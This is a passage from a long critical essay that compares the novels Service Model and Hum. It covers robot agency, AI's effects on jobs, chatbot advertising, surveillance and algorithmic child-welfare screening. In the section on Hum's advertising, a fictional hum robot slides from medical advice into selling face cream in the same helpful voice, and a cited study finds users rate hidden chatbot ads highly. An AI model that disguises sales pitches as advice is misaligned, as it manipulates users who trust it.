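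Uncharles also has no interest in freedom. At the Farm he looks at thousands of miserable conscripts and supposes that they are thankful to whoever planned their days. "How good it must be to have no choices or options", he thinks, in a passage on Goodreads. He badly misreads the conscripts, which is evidence against his understanding people. The remark makes more sense as being about himself, because he has had to make his own decisions since leaving the manor.

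Dawn's reviewer says that Uncharles registers what he sees without analyzing it. That is true of his walk to Diagnostics, past one neglected estate after another, but he later asks to report "an error in the way that everything works", which is a fair analysis of his world.

### Feelings that the narrator denies

One Goodreads reviewer jokes that Charles can't feel emotions, "as the book reminds us whenever Charles's emotions come up", which is very often. The denials begin in the opening chapter, which BingeBooks reproduces. When Charles met newer and more capable valets, he had "known no envy because what use was a robot who felt envy?" When House ended the weekly inspections, Charles felt "Nothing, of course", since a dissatisfied robot would have no point.

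A feeling could exist even if it were useless, so these arguments that it would be useless don't prove that Charles lacks it, though the narrator treats them as proof. The manor is full of useless things, including the suit he lays out every morning.

Charles tells people that he has no desire but to serve, and the narrator goes further by denying him even that, because it "wasn't a desire, just the way that he was made". But a desire can be part of the way someone is made, as the desire to eat is in people.

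The punctuation may be more revealing. In the first chapter, an ellipsis separates "feeling" from "Nothing". In a much later passage that the book blogger Tamaranth quotes, Uncharles has no duties and "the world creeps in". He notices that he has "just thought an ellipsis, and not for the first time", and finds the lapse profoundly unprofessional. The passage suggests that the earlier pauses were also his own, and that he has been hesitating over his feelings since the first chapter.

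The Wonk often translates for Uncharles. He tells her that any mention of "the… incident", presumably the murder, causes a conflict of drives and memories that uses disproportionate computing power and makes him less efficient. She calls this the longest-winded way she has ever heard of saying that it upsets him. Her translation is partly fair, since being upset also distracts people and makes them worse at their jobs, but he would describe the conflict the same way whether or not he felt anything.

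When the Wonk asks Uncharles whether they are friends, he replies that he has in the past "permitted you to formulate a new task for my queue". This is a significant concession from a robot who, in the manor, could not drop a pointless order without his master's authority. The Wonk has no authority over him, so he must have decided for himself to let her give him work.

Uncharles's inconsistency is surely deliberate, though it confuses some readers. The BiblioSanctum complains that a robot supposedly without emotion spends a lot of time pondering his existence, and that this makes his motives murky. The podcast Skiffy and Fanty presented its interview with Tchaikovsky as partly about "life as a robot that isn't sentient". Tchaikovsky told Bishop that as the book goes on, more may be happening inside Uncharles than the robot would admit. Even at the end, he said, it is an open question how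 far Uncharles is "a thinking and sapient being" and how far he is "simply sentient" and following a complicated chain of logic.

"Sentient" means different things in the two descriptions. Philosophers usually use it for the capacity to feel, which Uncharles says he lacks. Tchaikovsky seems to mean something more modest, such as taking in information and responding to it. He has left open whether Uncharles thinks, whereas "Become self-aware" is the first item on the task list in Pan Macmillan's blurb for a 2025 edition.

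### What the three jobs lack

The three jobs God finds for Uncharles in the wasteland help show what he means by service. SuperSummary describes them all as failures, and they fail for different reasons.

If Uncharles wanted only tasks to complete, the underground bunker might suit him even without a master. Some robots do keep working this way. Munro describes a forlorn valet in the ruins who offers tea from a single stained cup on behalf of a master who is beyond caring.

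The survivors who try to crucify Uncharles are human, but they have no use for a valet. King Ubot has subjects and an army, but he is a robot, and serving him is grim. When Ubot tears a hole in his own casing, Uncharles sees "damned labourers" inside, whose work keeps the king running.

Uncharles seems to need a human who wants a valet and lives in a way that gives a valet something to do. Doctor Washburn, the director of the Farm, met these conditions. Yet when Washburn had the Wonk conscripted, Uncharles, who still thought she was a robot, used the order to "be proactive" to get the system password, which freed her and cost him his position. He may not have foreseen losing the job, but a robot that cared only about having a master would have left the Wonk where Washburn had put her. Freeing her is better evidence of an inner life than anything Uncharles says about himself.

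His behavior in the other jobs is harder to interpret. The BookWyrm reader finds him complex enough to act unhappy in some of them while claiming that he can't be unhappy. In another passage on Goodreads, two subroutines "in the shape of wolves" argue over whether he should stay somewhere, and he lets them fight until one eats the other. In the parable about two wolves inside a person, the one the person feeds wins, but Uncharles feeds neither and waits for a result, as though the decision belonged to somebody else.

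Some of Uncharles's doubts in the wasteland come from somebody else. After he leaves the Wonk behind on God's advice, he hears her voice and takes it for a simulation running inside him. She is actually following him and using a homemade radio rig to send him messages disguised as his own thoughts. He evidently finds it believable that he would imagine her company. The mistake also shows that he cannot reliably tell his own thoughts from a radio broadcast.

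### Why he stops

God takes over Uncharles through the same flaw it used to kill his master, summons robots from the waiting room to help, and orders him to kill the Wonk. His hands close around her throat. She tears off her helmet, and he sees a human face. He then cuts his electronic communications, which God is using to control him, and tells the other robots to do the same. According to SuperSummary, this decision does not come from any task or directive.

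Tchaikovsky told Bishop that Uncharles doesn't think of doing things that won't serve his task queue, so refusing to obey God should never occur to him. No task explains the murder either, since his recordings of it showed no decision. God's remote control explains the murder, but it can't explain a refusal to obey God.

Uncharles may have a deeper rule against harming humans. The timing fits, because he stops after the helmet comes off. The order to the other robots fits too, since God was also using them against her. A Goodreads reviewer says the story uses Asimov's three laws of robotics, and the First Law would be such a rule.

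Much of the novel counts against a law that forbids robots to harm people. Armies of robots exist to kill, and robot orderlies keep thousands of conscripts underground. Uncharles treats his master's death mainly as a problem for his career, whereas Asimov's Herbie broke down over hurting people's feelings. Uncharles even considers himself very employable because he offers excellent service with "a very low, albeit nonzero, level of murder". He once found a subroutine for clothes that get dirty before anyone wears them, so he would probably have mentioned a rule against killing people if he had one. Such a rule could still be hidden from him, as the flaw in his firmware was.

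As a valet, Uncharles might also have a more practical reason to stop. He has been looking for a human to serve since he left home, and he has just discovered that the Wonk, whom he is holding by the throat, is human. SF Encyclopedia's *Tchaikovsky, Adrian* compares the novel's baffled robots with those in Brian Aldiss's story "But Who Can Replace a Man?" (1958). Aldiss's machines believe that humanity is dying out and start planning for themselves, but when they meet a starving man who demands food, they obey at once. Library Journal writes that the meaning Uncharles is looking for "has been right beside him all along", which is literally true if he spares the Wonk because she is a possible employer.

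This explains the timing without assuming a hidden law, but it doesn't explain why Uncharles helped her at the Farm. He also knows that he wants an employer, so he should have been able to trace the decision to that plan.

The case for a real choice depends partly on what Uncharles tells the other robots. In a line on Goodreads that appears to come from this scene, he says their internal logic will inform them that they can do their duties better, "whatever they may be, if they have control over their bodies". A valet could accept this argument for independence, and because it applies to any duties, it would work even on a robot that had forgotten its purpose. It would also have been an excellent reason to get off the conveyor at Data Compression, since he couldn't perform any duties once crushed into a cube. He didn't act on it then, so something about him has changed.

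The argument may not be his own reason for disconnecting, however. He had already stopped the librarians with an argument based on their duties, and he may just be good at finding what will persuade a robot. By disconnecting, he loses the signal that carried God's job offers, without having found a position.

Uncharles may also have a motive he cannot describe. Munro calls him "somewhat unreliable" and sees the beginnings of self-actualization under his formal language. The review at Broken Engines says he would deny wanting a purpose, or being able to want anything, but that his actions show he is mistaken. If so, finding no task in his queue does not show that he has no motive. He could easily miss one, since he also mistook a broadcast for his own thoughts.

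If every denial is a sign of hidden feeling, no denial could ever show that a feeling is absent. The explanation therefore needs support from what Uncharles does, and his actions at the Farm provide some.

Uncharles most likely came to care what happened to the Wonk and chose to act on it, although he had no word for caring except "task". People also act before they can say why. Whether it feels like anything to be him is undecided, and because he is a fictional character, there is no hidden fact that could settle it.

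### Looking for meaning and losing faith

Bhatia is more interested in whether a robot can find meaning outside its programming. He compares *Service Model* with another novel on the Clarke shortlist, *Thirteen Ways to Kill Lulabelle Rock*, in which an actress's robot double is programmed to kill the other doubles, but finds this harder as she goes on and comes to doubt her purpose. Uncharles, by contrast, looks for meaning by trying to do the same job for someone new, and never doubts his purpose, though the Wonk tries to persuade him that there is more to life.

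Meadow Party's reviewer reads Uncharles's search as a loss of faith, comparing him to an evangelical Christian who becomes an atheist but can't give up the trappings of the old belief. Even after meeting a God who is neither all-powerful nor infallible, Uncharles cannot let go of his programming.

The comparison fits the ending, where Uncharles still calls himself a valet in a world with hardly anyone to serve, but it fits the climax less well. There he gives up God as soon as God makes him attack his friend, but he keeps the wish to be useful. Somebody else gave him that wish, but he may still have chosen it, just as a doctor's daughter who becomes a doctor may have chosen medicine.

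### The epilogue

By the end, the Wonk argues that Uncharles is a person without relying on the virus. A Goodreads reviewer quotes a speech, evidently hers, in which she calls him "a thinking, feeling person as much as all the humans I ever met". She says that he may not want to be a person and that being a robot would be much easier, but that nobody gets to choose.

In the epilogue Uncharles contributes ideas to the new administration and shows concern for the Wonk, while insisting that he is only a valet. He also seems to be the one who suggests that "kind and ordered" is a better goal than justice. Changing the goal is the highest level on the scale of initiative that Robotics Through Science Fiction applied to his behavior at the Farm. A valet would be expected to value order, but his mention of kindness is more surprising because nobody in the manor ever gave him an order about it.

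Uncharles's manner also spreads to the robots that link with him, "as though it were catching". God was right that there was no Protagonist Virus, but Uncharles now behaves rather like a carrier of one. The phrase doesn't show that the other robots are acquiring free will, because they could be copying his habits without deciding anything. God's control also spread through electronic links, but it left its victims no choice, whereas Uncharles gave the robots from the waiting room a reason when he told them to disconnect, and they had to cut the links themselves.

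## May's lost job and her altered face

Uncharles loses his position after a murder, but May Webb, in *Hum*, loses hers because she and her colleagues did their work well. Phillips explains this in the novel's opening, which Book of the Month reproduces. Long before there were hums, a company hired May and many others to improve how artificial intelligence communicates. She spent years at a desk conversing with a network, and took satisfaction in its progress and her small part in it, until it "exceeded human training" and she and her colleagues had nothing left to teach it.

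Many reviewers blame the hums instead. KMUW (2024), a public radio station in Kansas, describes May as training robots until one of them replaced her. Reactor, a science fiction magazine, says she lost her job "to the robots", and Ciabattari told Phillips much the same in their interview. The hums and May's old job are probably connected, since she compares talking to a hum with her years of talking to the network. But when a robot takes over a job, the job still exists, as at May's pharmacy, where a hum hands out medicines that a person used to hand out. Nobody took over May's work, because the network had learned to talk and no longer needed training. Kirkus Reviews is more accurate when it says that her job had "rendered itself obsolete".

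In *Future Imperfect*, a review for The New Yorker, Waldman (2024) says that May trained the network "unwittingly". May certainly knew she was training it. She may not have foreseen that she would lose her job as a result, though anyone hired to bring a machine up to a human standard has some reason to expect the work to end once the machine reaches it.

### The family's money

May has been out of work for three months when Hum opens. Her husband Jem, once a photographer, uses an app to find odd jobs such as emptying mousetraps and cleaning out closets. According to SuperSummary, they are behind on the rent and need money for groceries and the children's medical care. Nova, May's closest friend and a former colleague, tells her about the face procedure. A scientist named Dr. Haight runs the start-up that is testing it.

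May's fee, ten months' salary, would not last long. If the family needs all of her former salary to break even, three months' worth would cover the time since the layoff, leaving seven. May pays the overdue rent and then spends a large part of the fee on four tickets to the Botanical Garden. When Jem suggests returning them, she lies and says the Garden does not give refunds.

Buying the tickets is financially reckless, but the fee was never going to solve the family's problem, because nobody is hiring people to teach the network to talk. The money could either postpone the next missed rent payment or pay for three nights among trees for May, whose childhood forest has burned down.

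Jem's own attempt to raise money is worse. He faked an accident in a pet store by jumping into a hum's path, then filed an insurance claim, which the insurer refused within minutes. Faking an accident with a networked robot is hard in a city full of cameras. He confesses this to May after the Bureau of Family Aid has opened its case against her, and she realizes that both parents will now look reckless.

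May and Jem are short of paid work, so they try to make money from their bodies. Phillips told ElGenaidi that as AI becomes more capable, she has "a very real concern about what people will do to make money".

### Sixty-eight points on a face

In the opening scene, a hum tattoos iridescent ink across May's face to change the 68 coordinates of her faceprint, which cameras use to identify her. Afterward she will be "close to invisible, as far as the system is concerned" (quoted in Ciabattari). People will barely notice the change, which Phillips describes as "faint shifts in shading" that make May look slightly unfamiliar, as if photographed from an odd angle.

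The number has a real counterpart in a common scheme for face software, which marks 68 points: 17 along the jaw, 10 on the eyebrows, 9 on the nose, 12 around the eyes and 20 around the mouth.

1. It finds a face in the picture and marks the points.
2. It uses them to rotate and scale the face into a standard position.
3. It reduces the face to a list of numbers, which should be nearly the same for any two photographs of one person.
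4. It compares the list with those on file and reports a match if one is close enough.

Ink can change where light and shadow seem to fall on May's face without changing her jaw. The program may then put some points in the wrong places or calculate different numbers. If those numbers differ too much from the ones on file, the program doesn't recognize her.

May takes part mainly for the money, though Phillips says being untrackable also intrigues May. After the Bureau opens its case, May contacts Dr. Haight's office to ask about reversing the procedure. A hum tells her that the trial was meant to improve surveillance, not resist it. Researchers were using her face to measure how quickly surveillance systems adapt to such disguises, and so to train the systems.

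This twist follows Adam Harvey's point, in Phillips's endnotes, that makeup designs can become training data. John Seabrook's article calls this "the paradox of the adversarial man" because trying to evade the machine may strengthen it.

Harvey's point depends on someone identifying the people the system failed to recognize. If a woman paints her face and walks past a camera, the system records her as a stranger. It can't connect that picture with her usual face, so the picture provides little information about how the makeup works. The start-up can make the connection because it knows who May is and can photograph her before and after the procedure. With enough such pairs, engineers could train a program to produce nearly the same numbers for a person's old and new faces. The DNA test that May must take to get her children back could supply the same information, because it ties her name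 to her new face.

How quickly the cameras learn to recognize an altered face also matters, because a disguise that works for a year may be worth having, while one that fails by the afternoon is useless. The figure Dr. Haight's researchers wanted would therefore be as useful to people designing disguises as to people designing cameras. The trial is a betrayal because May sold her face without knowing which of them would benefit. Waldman's word "unwittingly" fits this work better than her old job.

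### Phillips's four books

When Ciabattari asked about May's layoff, Phillips said she worries about "the ways in which our own labor can potentially make us obsolete". Her example was the use of books, including four of her own, to train generative AI. She also quoted the Authors Guild's announcement of the lawsuit it and 17 writers filed against OpenAI in September 2023. One of their lawyers, Rachel Geman, objected that the company had copied books "without offering any choices or providing any compensation".

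May had a choice and a salary, and she still fell behind on the rent. Consent and payment are worth having, but they do not remove the danger Phillips describes. A novelist who licensed her books for a fair price would face the same competition from the finished model as one whose books a company took without permission.

Novelists may have a protection that May and the others who trained the network lacked, because nobody cared whether a human did that work. Phillips told Vidich that it matters to her that a work of art has a human behind it. If enough readers feel the same way, a machine that writes well will not replace everyone who writes.

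### Paid to teach a replacement

Work like May's is now a large business. Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells training data to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each on average, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) describes doctors and lawyers training AI for Mercor, and reports that OpenAI was using former investment bankers to teach its models Wall Street's entry-level work. In July 2026, InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) reported that a Mercor listing offered financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to check how a model builds a portfolio, assesses risk and plans withdrawals in retirement.

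AI companies need these experts because most professional work has no automatic test. A model can learn programming largely by trial and error, since a computer can check whether the code runs, but there is no similar test for an advertisement or a financial analysis. The companies pay professionals to write the tests. Josh Dzieza describes the process in *You Could Be Next*, a 2026 feature for The Verge and New York Magazine that also appeared in Chinese on 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). On one project, contractors made up a question a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer, and listed in detail what made it ideal.

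For an advertisement, the list might add a point for naming the product in the first line and subtract one for a claim that nobody can verify. A model can then write thousands of advertisements and another program can score them without the copywriter. Her judgment is now in the list, so the company needs her again only if the list proves faulty or the company wants to teach the model something else.

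One of Dzieza's subjects, whom he calls Katya, had already lost work to AI. *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, beSpacific's reprint of the opening of his article, describes how she struggled as a freelance journalist, went to graduate school, and then moved into content marketing, where she found that AI had automated much of the work. An advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour led her to Mercor, where an AI named Melvin interviewed her. She joined several hundred people on a project for a client that the managers would not name. Like May, she enjoyed the work, and she said it felt like having a real job. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on an apartment. The project stopped two days after she joined it, and a few days later a supervisor said it was canceled.

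May at least had years of steady work before her layoff. Some contractors do better than Katya. In a passage that Longreads quotes, Dzieza mentions a playwright who makes $10,000 a month. But he thinks each assignment lasts only until machines can copy the skill, and that workers will eventually "run out of skills to sell".

Some workers who train AI know that it may replace them. Futurism reports that Katie Williams, a video editor who rates and captions clips for Mercor, joked to friends that she was training AI to take her job someday. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a reporter who has worked for Meta says that if AI were a car, "humans would be the fuel".

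It can still make sense for each of them to accept. If one financial adviser turns down $150 an hour, Mercor can hire another, and the model will learn the work anyway. The adviser who accepts keeps the whole fee, while any harm is spread across the profession. May was also one of many, so the network would probably have learned to talk just as well without her.

Employees are closer to May's position than contractors are, because one company can both record their work and dismiss them. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge, gives the example of Meta, which told its American staff in April 2026 that it would record their clicks, keystrokes and screens to show its models how people use computers. Staff could not opt out on a work laptop. That month Meta also announced that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce. But accounts conflict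 on whether the recordings trained any model, so the timing does not show that the dismissed workers had trained their replacements.

### Young workers who are not hired

These stories cannot show whether AI is reducing the number of jobs. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) by three Stanford researchers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who first published it in August 2025 and revised it a year later. The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, divides them into five groups, and follows employment in each from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

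By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers they had at the start, the exposed groups now had 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the other three.

Earlier versions of the paper gave 13% and then 16%, which makes the decline look faster than it was. Those figures came from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole. By the current measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025.

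May is atypical of the workers in this decline. She has an eight-year-old child and long experience, and her employer laid her off. In the ADP records, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Employers hired fewer young workers for the most exposed jobs, but those already in them did not become more likely to leave or lose them. Someone in May's line of work today would be more likely to miss out on the job at 23 than to lose it in middle age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California, so there may be exceptions.

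They also find that the decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Whether AI caused the decline is less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are about 18 percentage points behind those in the least exposed fifth. The gap halves to 9 points once they account for how many people in each occupation have college degrees. When they also account for interest rates and remote work, it falls to 8 points and could be due to chance. Graduates may be having trouble for some unrelated reason, or AI may be affecting exactly the jobs that graduates do, in which case the adjustment for degrees removes part of AI's effect.

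### What happened in Denmark

In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard could see who used AI, which the American researchers had to infer from people's occupations. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including journalism, marketing and customer support, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They first published their results in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), and the newer version is *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026).

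Humlum and Vestergaard then compared workers who had started using chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Pay and hours changed by almost the same amount in both groups, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking what the AI had written.

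This is strong evidence against the idea that firms were buying chatbots and then cutting their junior staff. But the records end in December 2024, and AI has become much more capable since. The comparison would also miss any effect that reached both kinds of workplace, for instance if employers everywhere put off hiring graduates until they saw what AI could do.

According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), an American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found the opposite, that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because they hired fewer juniors. The studies may disagree partly because they define adoption differently. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger identified adopters from job postings that asked for AI skills, while Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers what their employers encouraged. Firms that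 recruit AI specialists have probably changed more than firms that encourage their staff to use chatbots.

### Earlier recessions

Using government records, Tucker (2026) found in *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, but held steady in less exposed industries. Tucker estimates that monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring dropped almost immediately, which is hard to explain by replacement alone, since few employers could have reorganized their work around a chatbot within months. Some may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do.

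Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked whether the same thing had happened before. They measured how far young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen behind their employment elsewhere, then subtracted the same gap for older people. By this measure, the relative decline was about 16% by the end of 2025. It was about 15% during and after the 2001 recession and about 18% during and after the 2008–09 recession, both long before generative AI.

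In those recessions, however, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, and this time they apparently have not. This would happen if AI could do a beginner's work but not an experienced colleague's, or if employers were nervous for some other reason and chose to protect the staff they had. Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot attribute the decline to AI from their data. In a separate household survey that runs to September 2026, the size of the decline depends heavily on the method: one calculation gives about 12%, and another gives 2%, which could be due to chance.

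The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not the main cause, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. This is good evidence that something besides AI is making it harder for young people to find work, but AI could be contributing too. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know which vacancies employers chose not to fill and whether those employers were already using AI at the time.

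## The hum as helper, seller and investigator

Uncharles knew who his master was, but the Webbs don't own a hum, and the hums May meets work for somebody else, such as the start-up that altered her face, the pharmacy, the Botanical Garden or the Bureau of Family Aid. They speak to her kindly and often help her, but she rarely sets their tasks.

### Rosehip and cucumber

When the hum finishes tattooing May's face, it says, "Beautiful, May." According to the Los Angeles Times article *In a treeless dystopia run by robots, glimmers of humanity and hope*, she senses that it is admiring its own work. It writes her prescriptions, then offers to order a rejuvenating cream with rosehip and cucumber. May asks whether the cream is another prescription. "Not exactly," the hum says, and asks her to approve the transaction. David Lewis, who quotes the exchange in The Masters Review, notes that May kicks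 herself for not noticing when the hum switched into advertising.

The hum's switch from helping to selling is easy to miss because it keeps the same voice and stays on the subject of May's skin. In *Face Value*, Ho calls such advertisements "thinly veiled as helpful advice". The hum doesn't lie, since it more or less admits the truth when May asks, and it wants her permission before it charges her. But she has to think to ask, just after the hum has been working around her eyes with a needle.

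Hums advertise every few minutes unless somebody pays for quiet, according to The Bookseller's *Helen Phillips' timely new novel explores motherhood and family*. Phillips told Hicklin, in *Helen Phillips on a mother's primal love*, that a hum may offer someone earrings in the middle of what seemed a deep conversation, but can talk at a much deeper level once it is paid to stop. BookPage describes this as upgrading to the ad-free tier, but paying a streaming service removes the advertisements without changing the film, while paying a hum also makes it a wiser companion. Only people who can afford the upgrade get that companion, and May has just sold her face to pay the rent.

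The family's wooms, bunnies and phones are also cheap "thanks to the ads", in a passage that Whichbook's *Hum by Helen Phillips* reproduces, but rent is high. In Nautilus' *The Dark Underbelly of the Near Future* (2024), Phillips explains that advertisers value people's attention enough to subsidize the gadgets that capture it. A household can therefore have a woom for each of its four members and still fall behind on rent.

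Phillips took some of the novel's views from the sociologist Kenneth Gould. Creative Good's *A dystopian novel praising human connection* quotes his line that advertising aims "to rip a hole in your heart" and then fill it with plastic. Another of his lines is that "we are all villains" because the system offers only villainous options. Phillips told Schwartz, in *"Hum" asks what we can lose and what we can gain*, that a hum borrows this line. The line is generous to buyers, but it also conveniently excuses the hum, which sells face cream.

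Phillips would instead like an AI with no agenda except to be useful, wise and good for people, and with some sense of when to step back and let them connect with each other. She told Nautilus that this "may be a fantasy". In her interview with Vidich, she wondered what it would be like if a machine could gather humanity's ethical understanding and act on it, which people find so hard to do.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

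In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and said he regarded it as a last resort. On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, its cheapest subscription at $8 a month. The more expensive plans had no advertisements. Free users could turn them off if they accepted fewer messages a day.

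Under the rules OpenAI set out in *Our Approach to Advertising and Expanding Access to ChatGPT* (2026), advertisements are labeled and appear below the answer. Advertisers cannot influence what ChatGPT says or read the conversation, and OpenAI promised to keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. The hum would break these rules by recommending a face cream straight after a procedure, in the same voice as its medical advice.

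ChatGPT is closer to a hum in that people mostly get rid of the advertisements by paying. OpenAI also matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation and, if the user allows it, to earlier chats. Since December 2025, Meta has gone further by using what people tell its AI assistant to choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram, so a conversation without advertisements can still affect which ones they see later. Phillips had a similar experience when she saw advertisements for dishcloths after only thinking about them.

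It is harder to say whether a company can keep advertising separate from advice for long. In *Claude Is a Space to Think* (2026), Anthropic argued that it could not count on this and promised to keep its own chatbot free of advertisements. If a user mentions sleeping badly, for example, an assistant with nothing to sell would look into stress or habits, while a company that depends on advertising also has a reason to make its assistant look for a sale. Anthropic earns its money mainly from subscriptions and business customers, so the promise costs it less than it would cost a company with hundreds of millions of free users. Its argument is still good, because the incentive to look for a sale would remain even if every advertisement were labeled.

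A small experiment shows why the label matters. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers and tested it on 179 people. The participants had trouble spotting the advertising, and they rated answers with unlabeled advertisements more highly. When they learned about the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive. May goes from one reaction to the other within a few lines. However, the experiment tested advertisements inside an answer, and people may well find a labeled box below the answer easier to ignore.

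### What the Garden recorded

May goes to the Botanical Garden partly to get away from all this. On the first evening, music plays in the yard of the family's cottage, including a song she has been privately craving. She assumes Jem chose it and seizes his hand, feeling that he knows her. He tells her it is the Garden's automated playlist. This scene and the ones that follow are based on SuperSummary's account of the plot.

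The Garden films the family as well as guessing about them, using a camera in the lavender wreath above the parents' bed. May agreed to the filming in a long waiver that she signed at the gate without reading. The waiver gives the Garden a legal answer to any complaint, but it doesn't mean May knew about the camera.

When the children disappear, May runs into a service hallway and asks a hum for help. It plays footage on its torso, showing the children in the bath, May and Jem in bed, and then the children climbing the waterfall and leaving through a utility door. The footage continues beyond the wall, so the hum can evidently use the city's cameras too. Lu and Sy buy candy at a 7-Eleven and walk barefoot along a canal, and a car nearly hits them. Sy lies on the sidewalk crying, "Why did Mommy rip our wrists?"

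This hum does what May asks, and its help is valuable. It can give that help only because the Garden filmed her family without her really knowing.

May then finds the children walking with another hum. Sy kicks her in the shin and says, "You lost us", which suggests that she is his mother. But the hum can't scan her altered face and considers her fingerprint insufficient, so it tests all three of them before letting the children go. At the pharmacy, a hum had accepted her hand on its torso as identification. Handing over two children should require more proof than handing over pills. A kidnapper could also have an unrecognizable face, so the hum is protecting Lu and Sy even though it treats their mother as a stranger.

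Phillips pointed out to Ciabattari the irony that May now desperately needs help from the surveillance system that her new face evades. SF Encyclopedia's *Phillips, Helen* suggests that to avoid surveillance in such a world "may be to become less than human". At this moment, the system does not recognize May as a parent. Phillips also told Ciabattari about the opposite error, in which Michigan police wrongly arrested a man because of a faulty face match. A DNA test would guard against both missed and false matches.

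### May's own surveillance

The bunnies would have shown May where the children were. According to the Los Angeles Times, parents and local authorities use them to follow a child's location and vital signs, and children are not allowed to go without them. May normally relies on such tracking to follow her family's movements, and when Jem is out she slips into his woom to go through his search history.

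When ElGenaidi asked what the novel suggests about such complicity, Phillips called it "the question of the book". She said that through social media, the internet and shopping, people have helped put themselves under more surveillance than a government could have managed alone. She doesn't blame them, since neither governments nor companies protect them from it, and she admits to ordering from Amazon despite her concerns about the company. She told The Bookseller that while she was writing the novel, her ten-year-old daughter wanted to walk a mile to school by herself. Phillips agreed on condition that the girl wore a watch her mother could track.

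That compromise is easier to defend than May's search of the woom. Phillips's daughter knew about the watch and gained some independence from it, whereas Jem gains nothing from having his wife read his searches. May wants to know what he is thinking without asking him, and advertisers collect searches for a similar reason. The bunnies are harder to judge, because a parent has good reason to want to know where a six-year-old is, but May cannot get that information without the authorities getting it too.

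### Thirteen million views

Back home, May turns on her phone and finds 4,692 emails, mostly from strangers. Somebody has made a video from the Garden's footage. Its title calls her a neglectful mother with an "anti-cam face" who violently disconnected her children from their bunnies and abandoned them on a luxury vacation. Jem has known about it for two days and kept quiet to give her a little more peace.

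Everything in the video happened, but the editing reverses the order. May fell asleep, the children wandered off, and then she ran through the hallway looking for them. The video begins with May wild-eyed in the hallway, clutching the children's shoes, and cuts between her and the children in danger. It ends with her asleep on the rock. A viewer first sees a frightening woman and then a careless one, and has no reason to think that she was in the hallway because she had woken and was searching for the children.

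The title also leaves out Jem, who fell asleep on the same rock. May concludes that mothers are "more likely to get blamed for things", a line quoted in Shelf Awareness. Natalie Zutter, in Reactor's *Helen Phillips's Anti-Escapist Read Hum is Worth the Time* (2024), had expected a hum to betray May at some point. She finds the betrayal closer to present-day life than a robot uprising would be, because people routinely sign away their data to use an app. The Garden had the footage and May's signature, which was enough for a stranger to ruin her reputation, whether or not the hum in the hallway meant her any harm.

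### The guest at the head of the table

The Bureau of Family Aid calls to say it is investigating May for "negligent treatment of minors". A hum then comes to the apartment. The Los Angeles Times describes a visit in which May invites a hum to dinner and the children lead it to the head of the table. Lu asks for five place mats. The hum explains that it doesn't eat, then offers to pretend.

The dinner scene is charming, but the hum is also collecting evidence. A human caseworker has a similar conflict of interest, because she may be there to help a family but can also recommend taking the children away. A mother who admits to her that she is struggling may be giving evidence against herself. The hum has more power than a caseworker because it can compare what it sees at dinner with records from the rest of the mother's life. It is also easier to confide in. *Facing Motherhood in an Unrecognizable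 World* (Greenburger, 2024) quotes a line about elderly people who chose the company of hums over humans at the end of their lives. Phillips told Nautilus that she had learned from the sociologist Sherry Turkle how readily people attribute empathy to a robot that speaks kindly and makes eye contact.

Big Issue's *Hum by Helen Phillips review* calls the hums "worryingly nice but smothering", and Phillips would probably agree that they are worryingly nice. She told ElGenaidi that a friendly, cute robot is almost scarier than one that looks like a warrior, because people let it into their lives more easily. In the novel, for example, the Webbs set a place at the table for their hum.

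May fears a state that can judge her parenting as it happens. In his Locus review, *Hum by Helen Phillips*, Mond observes that working-class and poor families already live with this threat. He thinks the novel gets readers' attention by imposing it on a college-educated professional.

### A score from 1 to 20

Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used an algorithm called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which families to investigate.

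1. Somebody calls the county's hotline with a concern about a child.
2. The tool looks up records on the people in the household, such as earlier child-welfare reports, time in jail and use of public mental health services.
3. A statistical model, built from past cases, estimates how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years.
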